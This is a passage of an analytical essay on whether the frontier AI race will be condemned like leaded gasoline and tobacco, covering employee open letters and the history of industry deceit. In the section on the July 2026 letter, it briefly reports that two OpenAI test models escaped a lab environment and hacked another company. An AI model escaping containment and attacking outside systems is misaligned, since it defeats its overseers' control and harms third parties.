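# The race to build frontier AI and the judgment of later generations

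## The claim that later generations will condemn the AI race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of this work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (chiefly through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and several others in China. The historian Rutger Bregman, in his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, puts the American share of the world's computing power at 74 percent and the Chinese share at 14, so the race is between two countries as well as among firms.

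The competitors describe their goal in different ways. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence means one that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A nearer target is a system that can do AI research itself, so that each generation could help build the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). President Trump told a reporter in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and his November 2025 executive order compared the task to the Manhattan Project. Both appear in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026),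 a polemic against his policy.

Here, a developer is racing when it develops AI faster, or with less caution, than it would if no rival were doing the same. A company that would move just as fast without rivals may be reckless, but it is not racing. The evidence that rivalry changes conduct comes largely from the competitors. In a comment quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if a slower arrival would be better for humanity. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry whose leaders think a slowdown may become necessary, but in which no company can risk slowing down alone. These are self-reports, and people have some interest in blaming the competition for their own speed.

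### Who makes the claim

Some observers, and some of the competitors, say that later generations will see this race as people now see leaded gasoline, tobacco marketing or reckless nuclear testing. They are predicting retrospective condemnation, a widely shared later judgment that a past practice was a serious wrong and not merely a mistake.

The most developed comparison comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Chapter 12 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) opens with Thomas Midgley Jr., the engineer who put lead into gasoline. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website, they write that Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he called safe. They also discuss the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work supported the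 argument that cigarettes might not cause lung cancer. In their account, both men persuaded themselves that something dangerous was harmless. By contrast, they write, several heads of AI companies do not deny the danger, and some have put high probabilities on it. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to a profession that has grown used to the risk. They write that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit odds of catastrophe.

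In a passage reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the start-up Mechanize complains that the book rests on vague theory and that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is one. The complaint is fair about the Midgley story, which shows that clever engineers can deceive themselves about a hazard but not that AI is one. Readers need other grounds to believe that. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, takes roughly this position. It declines to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but agrees that psychological pressures are driving developers "recklessly forward".

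In a November 2025 interview for the CBS program *60 Minutes* (Fortune 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that an AI company that hid the risks could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. He was mainly faulting those companies for their silence. He was defending Anthropic's practice of publishing alarming findings about its own models, which he acknowledged some critics call safety theater (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). A developer could be as open about risks as Amodei asks and still race. He conceded "No one. Honestly, no one" when Anderson Cooper asked in the same interview who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to make such decisions.

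Employees have gone further than their employers. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company, according to Hadas Gold's CNN report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories write that AI capabilities may soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The term "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its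 own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) listed 1,134 signatories on July 28, 267 of them anonymous, and Deseret News counted 1,376 about a week later. They were still a small minority of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi, uses staff numbers from LinkedIn to make a rough estimate that 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind had signed.

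The letter makes no moral judgment and does not mention later generations. It asks only for the means to bring about a slowdown, not for a slowdown now, and thezvi thinks this restraint is why so many people could sign. Soares, whose reaction the same post reprints, called the letter "softpedaling" and said that if experts disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. The letter is good evidence that many insiders see a dangerous race, but it is not evidence that a thousand of them expect later generations to condemn it.

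Some signatories added blunter personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that nobody will leave unilaterally, and Laura Weidinger of Google of a "mindless race". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, in a comment that Deseret News reprinted, called building systems that nobody yet knows how to control "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Alex Zhao of OpenAI recalled the fear within the Manhattan Project that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Andy Neals of Anthropic comes closest to the claim about later judgment, though he imagines the signatories themselves looking back in a few years. He hopes that "our future selves" will not ask why nobody acted in time.

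Bratrud (2025) wrote in *You're not ready for the AI revolution*, a commentary for the Minnesota Star Tribune, that political leaders "will be damned by history — assuming history still exists" if they fail to respond to the risks. The commentary also likens them to the statesmen who sleepwalked into the First World War. An essay on the Manhattan Project in Common Dreams calls the heads of the AI companies "the Herman Kahns of our time", after the strategist who estimated in 1960 that most survivors of a nuclear war that killed up to 160 million Americans would still live happy lives. Bratrud blames politicians, the essayist blames executives, and Neals worries about himself and his colleagues.

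### Forecast, charge and warning

A sentence such as Bratrud's can be doing any of three jobs, and a reader has to test it differently for each.

The claim can be a forecast of opinion, which someone could in principle check by asking people in 2080 what they think of the 2020s. The forecast might come true even if the developers did nothing wrong, because later judges can be unfair. It might also fail even if they did a great wrong, for instance if nobody survives to say so, or if the winners of the race come to control what people learn about it.

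The claim can also be a moral charge against people today, with later generations cited as likely to agree. Such a charge depends on what people are doing now and what they know while doing it, not on what later generations will think. Many of the harshest statements of 2026 make the charge without mentioning future generations. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on AI safety accuse the laboratories of a "breakneck" race that puts capability before safety. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*). *AI eye-opener*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, also accuses each company of excusing itself on the grounds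 that someone else would build the technology anyway.

The claim can also be a warning meant to move people. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 percent and fears that even one on the scale of Hiroshima would not bring governments together. Bregman compares people on the political left who dismiss AI with the climate deniers of twenty years ago. He wants to frighten his readers into action, yet he rejects a moratorium and urges Europe to build data centers faster, so a writer can appeal to historical shame without calling for a halt. If leaders heed Bratrud's warning, the condemnation he describes will never come. He would be delighted, and he would not have been wrong, because his claim is conditional.

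Most of the statements serve more than one of these purposes. The Midgley chapter is a charge and a warning, but it can hardly be a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to leave nobody alive "to learn and try again", as they write in the If Anyone Builds It essay, so on their view no later generation will compare AI developers with Midgley.

### Better values, or the same values and more knowledge

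People condemn the past in two ways. One is to judge it by better values, and slavery is the standard example. Slaveholders knew what they were doing to the people they owned, and more information about the consequences would not have changed many of their minds. The wider society later granted enslaved people a moral standing that they themselves, and many of their contemporaries, already recognized. Predicting this kind of condemnation requires guessing how morality will develop.

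People today condemn leaded gasoline by values that people already held in the 1920s, but with more knowledge of what the lead did. Nobody then thought it acceptable to poison children for smoother engines, and people still hold the same rule against harming others for profit. A disaster that nobody could have foreseen is a mistake or a misfortune, so full condemnation also requires that the people responsible knew of the danger, or could have found out and preferred not to.

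The claim about AI is mostly of the leaded-gasoline kind, because its proponents appeal to values people already hold. Their premises are that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives and wrong to hide a danger from those exposed to it, and AI executives profess to agree. The comparison with bridges works only because the audience already accepts the engineers' standard. Neals's future selves would also be the same people with the same values, looking back once they knew the outcome. This makes the prediction easier in one respect, since it does not require guessing the ethics of the next century. It is harder in another because, while slavery would have been wrong however the plantation economy turned out, a condemnation that relies on knowing what happened depends on how events turn out.

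Standards of acceptable risk can tighten while the underlying value stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the history of anesthesia, in which practitioners for more than two decades accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's, apparently because it seemed low compared with the risks of surgery. People already thought patients' deaths mattered, but they came to expect more care. Later generations might judge today's tolerance for AI risk in the same way, even if nothing terrible happens.

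A minority in the field does disagree about values. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is said to have called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital forms of life, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligence. If opinion moved toward Page and Sutton, later generations might blame the present for its caution or for how it treated the machines. People who now predict that the race will be condemned do not have that judgment in mind.

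### The argument in four premises

With the rhetoric removed, the case has this shape:

1. Later generations rightly condemn certain practices of the past, among them the sale of leaded gasoline, the marketing of cigarettes and reckless nuclear testing.
2. The race to build frontier AI shares the features that earned those practices their condemnation.
3. So later generations will condemn the AI race.
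4. So people should act differently now.

The third and fourth lines are, strictly speaking, intermediate conclusions, but each needs so much support of its own that it is better to treat them as premises too.

The first claim depends heavily on the word "rightly". If people condemn Midgley or the cigarette makers only because things turned out badly, their verdict is a poor guide to other cases. The choice of cases also matters, because starting from practices that everyone now deplores leaves out the technologies that people feared but that proved harmless.

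The second premise depends on why the earlier cases were condemned, and the claimants disagree about that. Amodei points to concealment. Yudkowsky and Soares point to self-deception in Midgley's case and, in the case of the AI companies, to a tolerance of open danger that no other branch of engineering would allow. Coxon objects that the companies stake the lives of people outside them, and The Tribune objects to the excuse that others would do it anyway. The choice among these can reverse the result. An executive who tells a television audience that his product might cause a catastrophe is plainly unlike a cigarette maker if the offense was concealment, but his candor is evidence against him if the offense was going ahead despite knowing of a grave danger to others.

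The third premise does not follow from the second, because a practice can deserve condemnation without receiving it. It can share every relevant feature with leaded gasoline and still escape condemnation because no harm followed, because its benefits were large enough that people ignored the complaints, or because nobody was left to judge it. The third premise therefore needs assumptions about how events turn out and what kind of people, or other minds, will do the judging.

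The fourth premise is vague about who should do what. Coxon left his job. The state legislators call on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, while the July signatories want governments to prepare one. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bregman wants treaties, more expertise inside government and more construction. All of them could accept the first three premises and disagree about the fourth. One can also accept the fourth without the third, because if the race has the features that made the older practices wrong, that is already a reason to change course, whatever anyone thinks of it in 2080. Those who still appeal to posterity need to explain what its opinion adds. It might be evidence, if later judges are likely to see more clearly than people with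 money and careers at stake, or it might only make an existing reason harder to ignore.

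## Leaded gasoline and tobacco marketing: what is condemned, and why

People condemn the makers of leaded gasoline and cigarettes for doing great harm, misleading the public about it, poisoning or recruiting children, dismissing safer alternatives, and continuing to sell after the evidence of harm was clear. Another industry might share only some of these features, so it matters which of them led to the condemnation. That depends largely on who knew what and when.

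### Leaded gasoline: warnings before the first sale

Early car engines suffered from knock, the premature ignition of fuel in the cylinder, which limited their power. On December 9, 1921, Thomas Midgley's group at the General Motors (GM) laboratories in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline would stop it. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) draws on company papers to reconstruct what followed. The group had found other additives, at least one of them technically better, but a penny's worth of lead would treat a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley estimated that lead could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and bring in about $36 million a year.

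Lead was a notorious poison, and several scientists wrote to Midgley or to his superior, Charles Kettering, to warn them about this compound in particular. Charles Kraus, who had worked on it for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and blamed it for the death of one of his dissertation examiners. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that in 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead oxide dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked GM's chairman whether the company had taken public health into account. Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the lead in the average street to be undetectable. Sales began in February 1923.

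So before GM sold any leaded gasoline, its managers knew that lead was a poison, that experts expected it to build up in city streets, and that GM had no measurements of its own. They did not know that small doses harm children's brains, which nobody had yet shown. They were also in a hurry. In 1923 Irénée du Pont, whose chemical company was to make the additive, told his technical director to treat the work "like a war order", because each day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

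In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, with DuPont as a partner. They kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and its sales literature. That October, workers at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died within a week. Others had already died at the GM and DuPont plants. Death counts for the three sites range from 11 in Needleman and Gee to 19 in one of Kovarik's tallies. DuPont engineers had visited Bayway in September and found its precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential history that a member of DuPont's legal staff wrote in 1936. At a press conference on October 30, Midgley poured the fluid over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute, and blamed the injuries on workers who had not followed instructions.

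New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for May 20, 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had refused to study the additive for GM because the terms left him too little freedom. He now predicted that lead poisoning would come on so insidiously that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's foremost authority on lead, said it was possible to control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country. She told Kettering in the hallway that he was "nothing but a murderer", according to a GM researcher who witnessed it.

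Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation answered that motor fuels were essential to civilization. He asked whether industry should give up an "apparent gift of God" because some animals had died in experiments. Some public health officials took his side. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, was ready to call leaded gasoline safe because no poisonings had come to light in 27 months of public use. A week earlier he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to keep lead from the general public, but he feared that progress could not go on under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations".

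A committee of medical experts then had about seven months to study 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but added that longer exposure might still lead to chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service did not continue the investigation, and Needleman and Gee write that for the next forty years Ethyl and GM conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive.

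### The denial of alternatives

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could reduce engine knock, though he knew this was untrue. In October 1921 he had driven a car on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis, where he praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". In 1922 he had published a paper that listed alcohol and benzene among the substances known to reduce knock. A US Commerce Department report from the same month as the Surgeon General's conference showed that some two dozen other countries routinely blended alcohol into their fuel. The Surgeon General had meant to spend several days of the conference on alternatives, but it ended after one day.

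The merits of the alternatives are harder to judge. Midgley had warned in 1921 that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, but in 1925 an employee of Ford, a competitor of GM, told a member of the expert committee that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents to make. Benzene, which several companies already sold in blends, was later found to cause cancer. A 1986 textbook on lead still stated that nobody had found a cost-effective substitute. Kovarik, who has argued at length for alcohol, thinks historians accepted that claim too easily. Whatever the economics, Midgley and Kettering told a government inquiry and the public something that their own work contradicted, which kept the cost of doing without lead from being properly considered.

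### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, became Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and GM had paid to set up. He and the industry followed an approach that historians sometimes call the Kehoe rule, under which anyone who wanted to stop a product had to prove that it did harm, and until then its makers could go on selling it. Henderson had demanded the reverse, that nobody introduce such a terrible poison until there was "absolute proof" that it did not endanger the public.

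Henderson's standard is too strict for general use because very few products could meet it. Hayhurst had a point when he wrote that the same argument would apply to a "thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. Kehoe's rule can work fairly well when harm appears quickly and someone independent is looking for it. With leaded gasoline, the harm was slow, and the companies that profited from the absence of proof also controlled the research that might have provided it.

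Kehoe's own studies show how this kept the proof from appearing. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men in other jobs at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that its presence alone could not be a sign of poisoning. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing lead. Kehoe then went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there too, and decided that lead in the body was natural. He set the level at which adults would show symptoms at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood. By the early 1990s, US authorities had set the level of concern for children at 10.

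Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, undermined this reasoning. He had needed extremely clean samples to measure the age of the earth, and he kept finding lead everywhere. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Patterson and his colleagues later estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as preindustrial people. Kehoe, who reviewed the 1965 paper, recommended that the journal publish it so that others could demolish it. Patterson's longstanding contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended soon afterward, and members of his university's board tried to have him fired.

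Herbert Needleman, one of the historians of this episode, also supplied the evidence about children. He measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and reported in 1979 that those with more lead had lower IQ scores, by about five points on average. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at relatively low exposure dates from that year. A scientist working with the lead industries accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 a law firm that represented Ethyl prompted a federal inquiry into his work. He was vindicated both times.

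That date matters for judging Midgley and Kettering. People now condemn leaded gasoline chiefly for what it did to children's minds. Neither man could have known of that effect in 1923, but both could have known that they were exposing the public to a cumulative poison without having tested it. The managers who defended the product after 1965, and especially after 1979, had much less excuse for not knowing the harm.

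### What lead cost

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans alive in 2015 had lost to childhood lead exposure. They used a national health survey that measured lead in the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when no such survey existed, they inferred children's blood lead from the amount of leaded gasoline the country burned each year, because the two were closely correlated once measurement began. They then grouped people by birth year and level of exposure and assigned each group an IQ loss based on an earlier pooled analysis of children in several countries.

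The estimated loss totaled about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an estimated 5.9 points each. McFarland and colleagues estimate that 170 million Americans had more than 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in early childhood, give or take 2.8 million at 80 percent confidence. They give no such margin for the IQ loss, which also depends on the pooled analysis and on the projection back to 1940. The total includes the effects of lead from paint and other sources, so it overstates the loss from gasoline alone. It also leaves out everyone who was born before 1940 or had died by 2015.

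Estimates of deaths vary more widely. The Global Burden of Disease study, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, estimated 0.9 million for 2019, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025). The institute's estimate for 2021 was 1.5 million, according to WHO's *Exposure to lead*, and WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) gives more than 3.5 million for 2023. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) had already estimated 5.5 million for 2019, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.3 to 8.3 million. It also estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points that year.

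Estimates of deaths from lead rose several-fold between 2019 and 2023 because researchers changed their view of how lead kills, not because exposure rose that much. The older estimates counted mainly the heart disease that lead causes by raising blood pressure, and the newer ones attribute more heart disease to lead. A new study moved lead from 18th to eighth place among the world's risk factors for death, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*.

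These death counts cover all lead exposure, including battery recycling, paint and contaminated food, so none of them isolates gasoline. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana place 90 to 95 percent of the burden in low- and middle-income countries. Lead from gasoline still contributes, because the body stores lead in bone and releases it in later life, and dust from old traffic still blows about. Chen and colleagues report that lead left over from gasoline makes up about 30 to 40 percent of the lead in London's airborne particles. They also conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half of the world's people had blood lead levels that would prompt action today.

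### Did converters or condemnation end it?

By one common account, refiners stopped adding lead to gasoline because it ruined catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas over a platinum surface. GM sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit converters to meet the new Clean Air Act, so its new cars would need unleaded fuel. If that is the whole story, the health argument failed for fifty years and succeeded only when a large company's interests changed, and people condemned leaded gasoline only once they could do without it.

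Needleman and Gee lean toward this view of the American case, and remark that the poisoning of a technology apparently mattered more than the poisoning of people. In the same chapter, the policy scholar Nigel Haigh similarly traces the 1985 European directive that brought in unleaded gasoline to two unrelated campaigns, a British one about children's health and a German one about dying forests, which required catalytic converters. He thinks the directive might not have passed, or not so quickly, without both.

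Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who drafted the health rule on leaded gasoline at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), tell the American story differently in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. One EPA rule required essentially lead-free gasoline for new cars with converters. The separate health rule, which the EPA issued in December 1973, limited lead in the gasoline supply as a whole, so that cars already on the road would emit less too. Opponents of the health rule argued that new cars would need lead-free fuel anyway, so the problem would go away as old cars wore out. Bridbord and Hanson wanted faster progress and a safeguard in case somebody invented emission controls that could tolerate lead.

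The health rule nearly failed. The federal health department opposed it, and its secretary wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. An environmental group had to sue to force the EPA to decide. Ethyl and DuPont then challenged the rule in court, and a panel of judges threw it out as "arbitrary and capricious". In March 1976 the full appeals court restored it and held that the law allowed the agency to act before anyone had proved actual harm. That decision legally ended the Kehoe rule for leaded gasoline in the United States.

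Bridbord and Hanson have an obvious interest in showing that their own rule mattered, but other evidence supports them in part. Germany limited the lead in all gasoline in 1972 and again in 1976, on scientific advice and well before converters were common there. In the United States, a gallon held about 2.2 grams of lead before 1970, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. Leaded fuel still made up 40 percent of sales in 1985, when the EPA cut the lead it allowed in a gallon from 1.1 grams to 0.5, and then to 0.1 in January 1986. Cars with converters were already supposed to run on unleaded fuel, so converters alone do not explain such a steep cut in the lead allowed in leaded fuel. *Impact of in utero airborne lead exposure on long-run adult socio-economic outcomes* notes that the government's benefit-cost analysis of the phase-out counted the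 lifelong effects of childhood exposure.

Concern for health therefore helped cause the change, while the converter made it cheaper and harder to reverse. Moral condemnation of the people who sold lead mostly came later. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers who argued over the phase-out in 1974 knew about the controversy of the 1920s. As late as 1996, a biographical article on Kettering treated Bayway as a minor problem in a great inventor's career.

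The phase-out also produced some of the evidence for the later verdict. In the 1970s nearly every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so researchers had very few children with lower levels for comparison. Bridbord and Hanson write that nobody could have identified the effects at low levels until the phase-out had begun. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead going into gasoline fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent, which made it much harder to argue that gasoline was a minor source. The United States banned the last leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

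### Cigarettes: a campaign against the evidence

The cigarette companies faced direct evidence of harm to their customers at a much earlier stage. In May 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that nearly all the men among 684 lung cancer patients had been long-term, fairly heavy smokers. In September Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a British study in the *British Medical Journal* that compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 other hospital patients of the same sex and similar age. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, against 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group.

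In studies of this kind, patients may misremember how much they smoked, and some inherited trait might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer, as Ronald Fisher later argued. By 1954 Doll and Hill, and Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn in the United States, had results from studies that asked men about smoking first and counted the deaths afterward. This dealt with the memory problem but not with Fisher's objection. A few able scientists still had doubts, and the industry exploited them.

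The companies had inside knowledge too. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. That December Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that cigarette tar caused tumors on the skin of mice. That same month the heads of most leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

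On January 4, 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research. A reader in 1954 could have taken this as an honest, if self-interested, reading of unfinished science. The statement looks worse because of how the companies behaved over the next four decades. Their research committee funded much respectable biology that had little bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". A 1969 memorandum from the same company contains the phrase "Doubt is our product".

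In January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General reviewed thousands of articles and concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry had been able to vet the committee's members. Congress required a mild warning on packages from 1966, and broadcast advertising of cigarettes ended in 1971. The companies kept publicly disputing that smoking had been shown to cause disease. Total US cigarette sales did not peak until 1981. In 2014 the Surgeon General's office estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report, including about 2.5 million nonsmokers exposed to secondhand smoke. Such estimates compare the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers, and they are firmer than those for lead because almost everyone knows whether they smoked.

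For forty years the tobacco companies paid no smoker damages. Their lawyers argued both that the link to cancer was unproven and that smokers had chosen a risk everyone knew about, two defenses that are hard to reconcile. Their position weakened after 1994, when thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers leaked and further lawsuits brought out many more. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop aiming their advertising at young people, stop using cartoon characters, and close the industry's main lobbying and research bodies. The settlement is weak evidence of a moral verdict, because the companies admitted no wrongdoing and recovered much of the money by raising prices.

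The judgment of August 2006 is better evidence. The US government had sued the companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law designed mainly for organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to defraud the public. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled the nicotine in cigarettes to keep people smoking, and that secondhand smoke is dangerous. She also found that they had sold "light" cigarettes as healthier, knowing they were not, and had suppressed research and destroyed documents. They had marketed to people under 21 to replace smokers who quit or died, and denied doing it. An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009, though higher courts did not let the government recover the companies' past profits.

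### How much of the verdict rests on deceit

The government sued the tobacco companies under a racketeering law and alleged mail and wire fraud, which are crimes of deception. Selling a lethal product was legal and remains so. Kessler could therefore condemn the companies for deceit without deciding whether the trade itself was wrong, so her judgment does not show that lying was their real offense.

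Kessler's treatment of one defendant, Liggett, shows how much deceit counted in law. In the late 1990s Liggett broke with the other manufacturers and acknowledged that smoking causes disease and is addictive, but it kept making cigarettes. Kessler imposed no remedies on it because she saw no reasonable likelihood that it would commit further fraud. Public opinion seems to follow a similar pattern, though less consistently. Cigarette makers now openly concede the danger, and they attract less anger than the executives who denied it, even from people who think they should not be selling cigarettes.

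The tobacco companies' deceit matters so much partly because smokers choose to smoke. An adult who understands the risk and accepts it has a weaker complaint than one whom the seller has misled, and for decades juries awarded smokers nothing because they had chosen to take the risk. By lying about the danger and about addiction, the companies undermined the consent that was their best defense. Marketing to the young makes their conduct worse for the same reason, since a fifteen-year-old's choice to take up an addictive habit would be a poor excuse even for a company that told the whole truth.

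Leaded gasoline is different because nobody chose to breathe its exhaust. A child beside a busy road had no say, and full disclosure by Ethyl would not have given her one. Hamilton called Kettering a murderer in 1925, decades before historians opened the company files. She already knew that workers had died, that lead was a poison, and that Kettering was determined to spread it. Her charge would stand even if every statement by GM had been sincere. Deceit did make the case against the lead companies worse. By denying that alternatives existed, they made the harm seem unavoidable if people were to have cars, and by controlling the research they prolonged it. But being candid about a risk does little to excuse imposing it on people who never agreed to it, which is relevant to the AI companies that publish the dangers of their own systems.

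This kind of condemnation seems to require both serious harm and something that defeats the excuse of ignorance. Roman winemakers sweetened their wine with lead, probably seriously harming the people who drank it, but hardly anyone thinks of them as wrongdoers. The cigarette companies' lies would have drawn little notice if cigarettes had proved harmless. Deceit is strong evidence against ignorance because people rarely conceal what they do not suspect. Carrying on after the evidence is in also defeats the excuse. That is the simplest charge against the lead companies after 1979 and the cigarette companies after 1964, and it can be made without evidence from secret internal documents.

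### The delay between warning and verdict

Specific warnings about leaded gasoline date from 1922. The first national rule in the United States to limit it for health reasons came 51 years later. Sales for road use ended there after 74 years and worldwide after 99. It is harder to date when people generally came to regard the sellers as culpable. A popular history still celebrated Kettering in 1996, and Kovarik complained in 2005 that American historians saw the episode as heroic, which suggests that the moral verdict took roughly 75 to 85 years. Some of the public has probably never heard of the case.

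The evidence against cigarettes dates from 1950, or from 1939 if one counts a German study by Franz Müller that few people outside Germany noticed. The Surgeon General's committee reached its finding on lung cancer only 14 years after 1950, in 1964. A settled judgment against the companies took about half a century, until roughly 1998 to 2006. Independent scientists probably account for much of the difference from lead. Doll and Hill worked for public bodies and could publish what they found, whereas Kehoe's laboratory did almost all the research on lead until Patterson entered the field. In both cases the judgment about conduct came later than the judgment about health, because the documents showing what the companies had known came out last.

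The warnings proved right in both cases, so these delays are weak evidence of how long a warning usually takes to be confirmed or dismissed. The delays were long enough that the people responsible did not face the verdict. Midgley died in 1944 and Kettering in 1958, both with their reputations intact, and the defendants in Kessler's court were companies and trade bodies rather than the men who had met at the Plaza.

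## Nuclear testing: a race, its victims and one gamble with everyone

The governments that tested nuclear weapons had a better excuse than General Motors or the cigarette companies. From 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union each faced a hostile power with nuclear weapons, and officials on both sides believed they could lose their country if they fell behind. People who compare AI development with nuclear testing often treat two different things as one. The first is the open-air bomb tests between 1945 and 1980, which spread radioactive fallout over the whole planet and killed people. The second is a fear among physicists that the first test, in July 1945, might set fire to the atmosphere.

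### Castle Bravo

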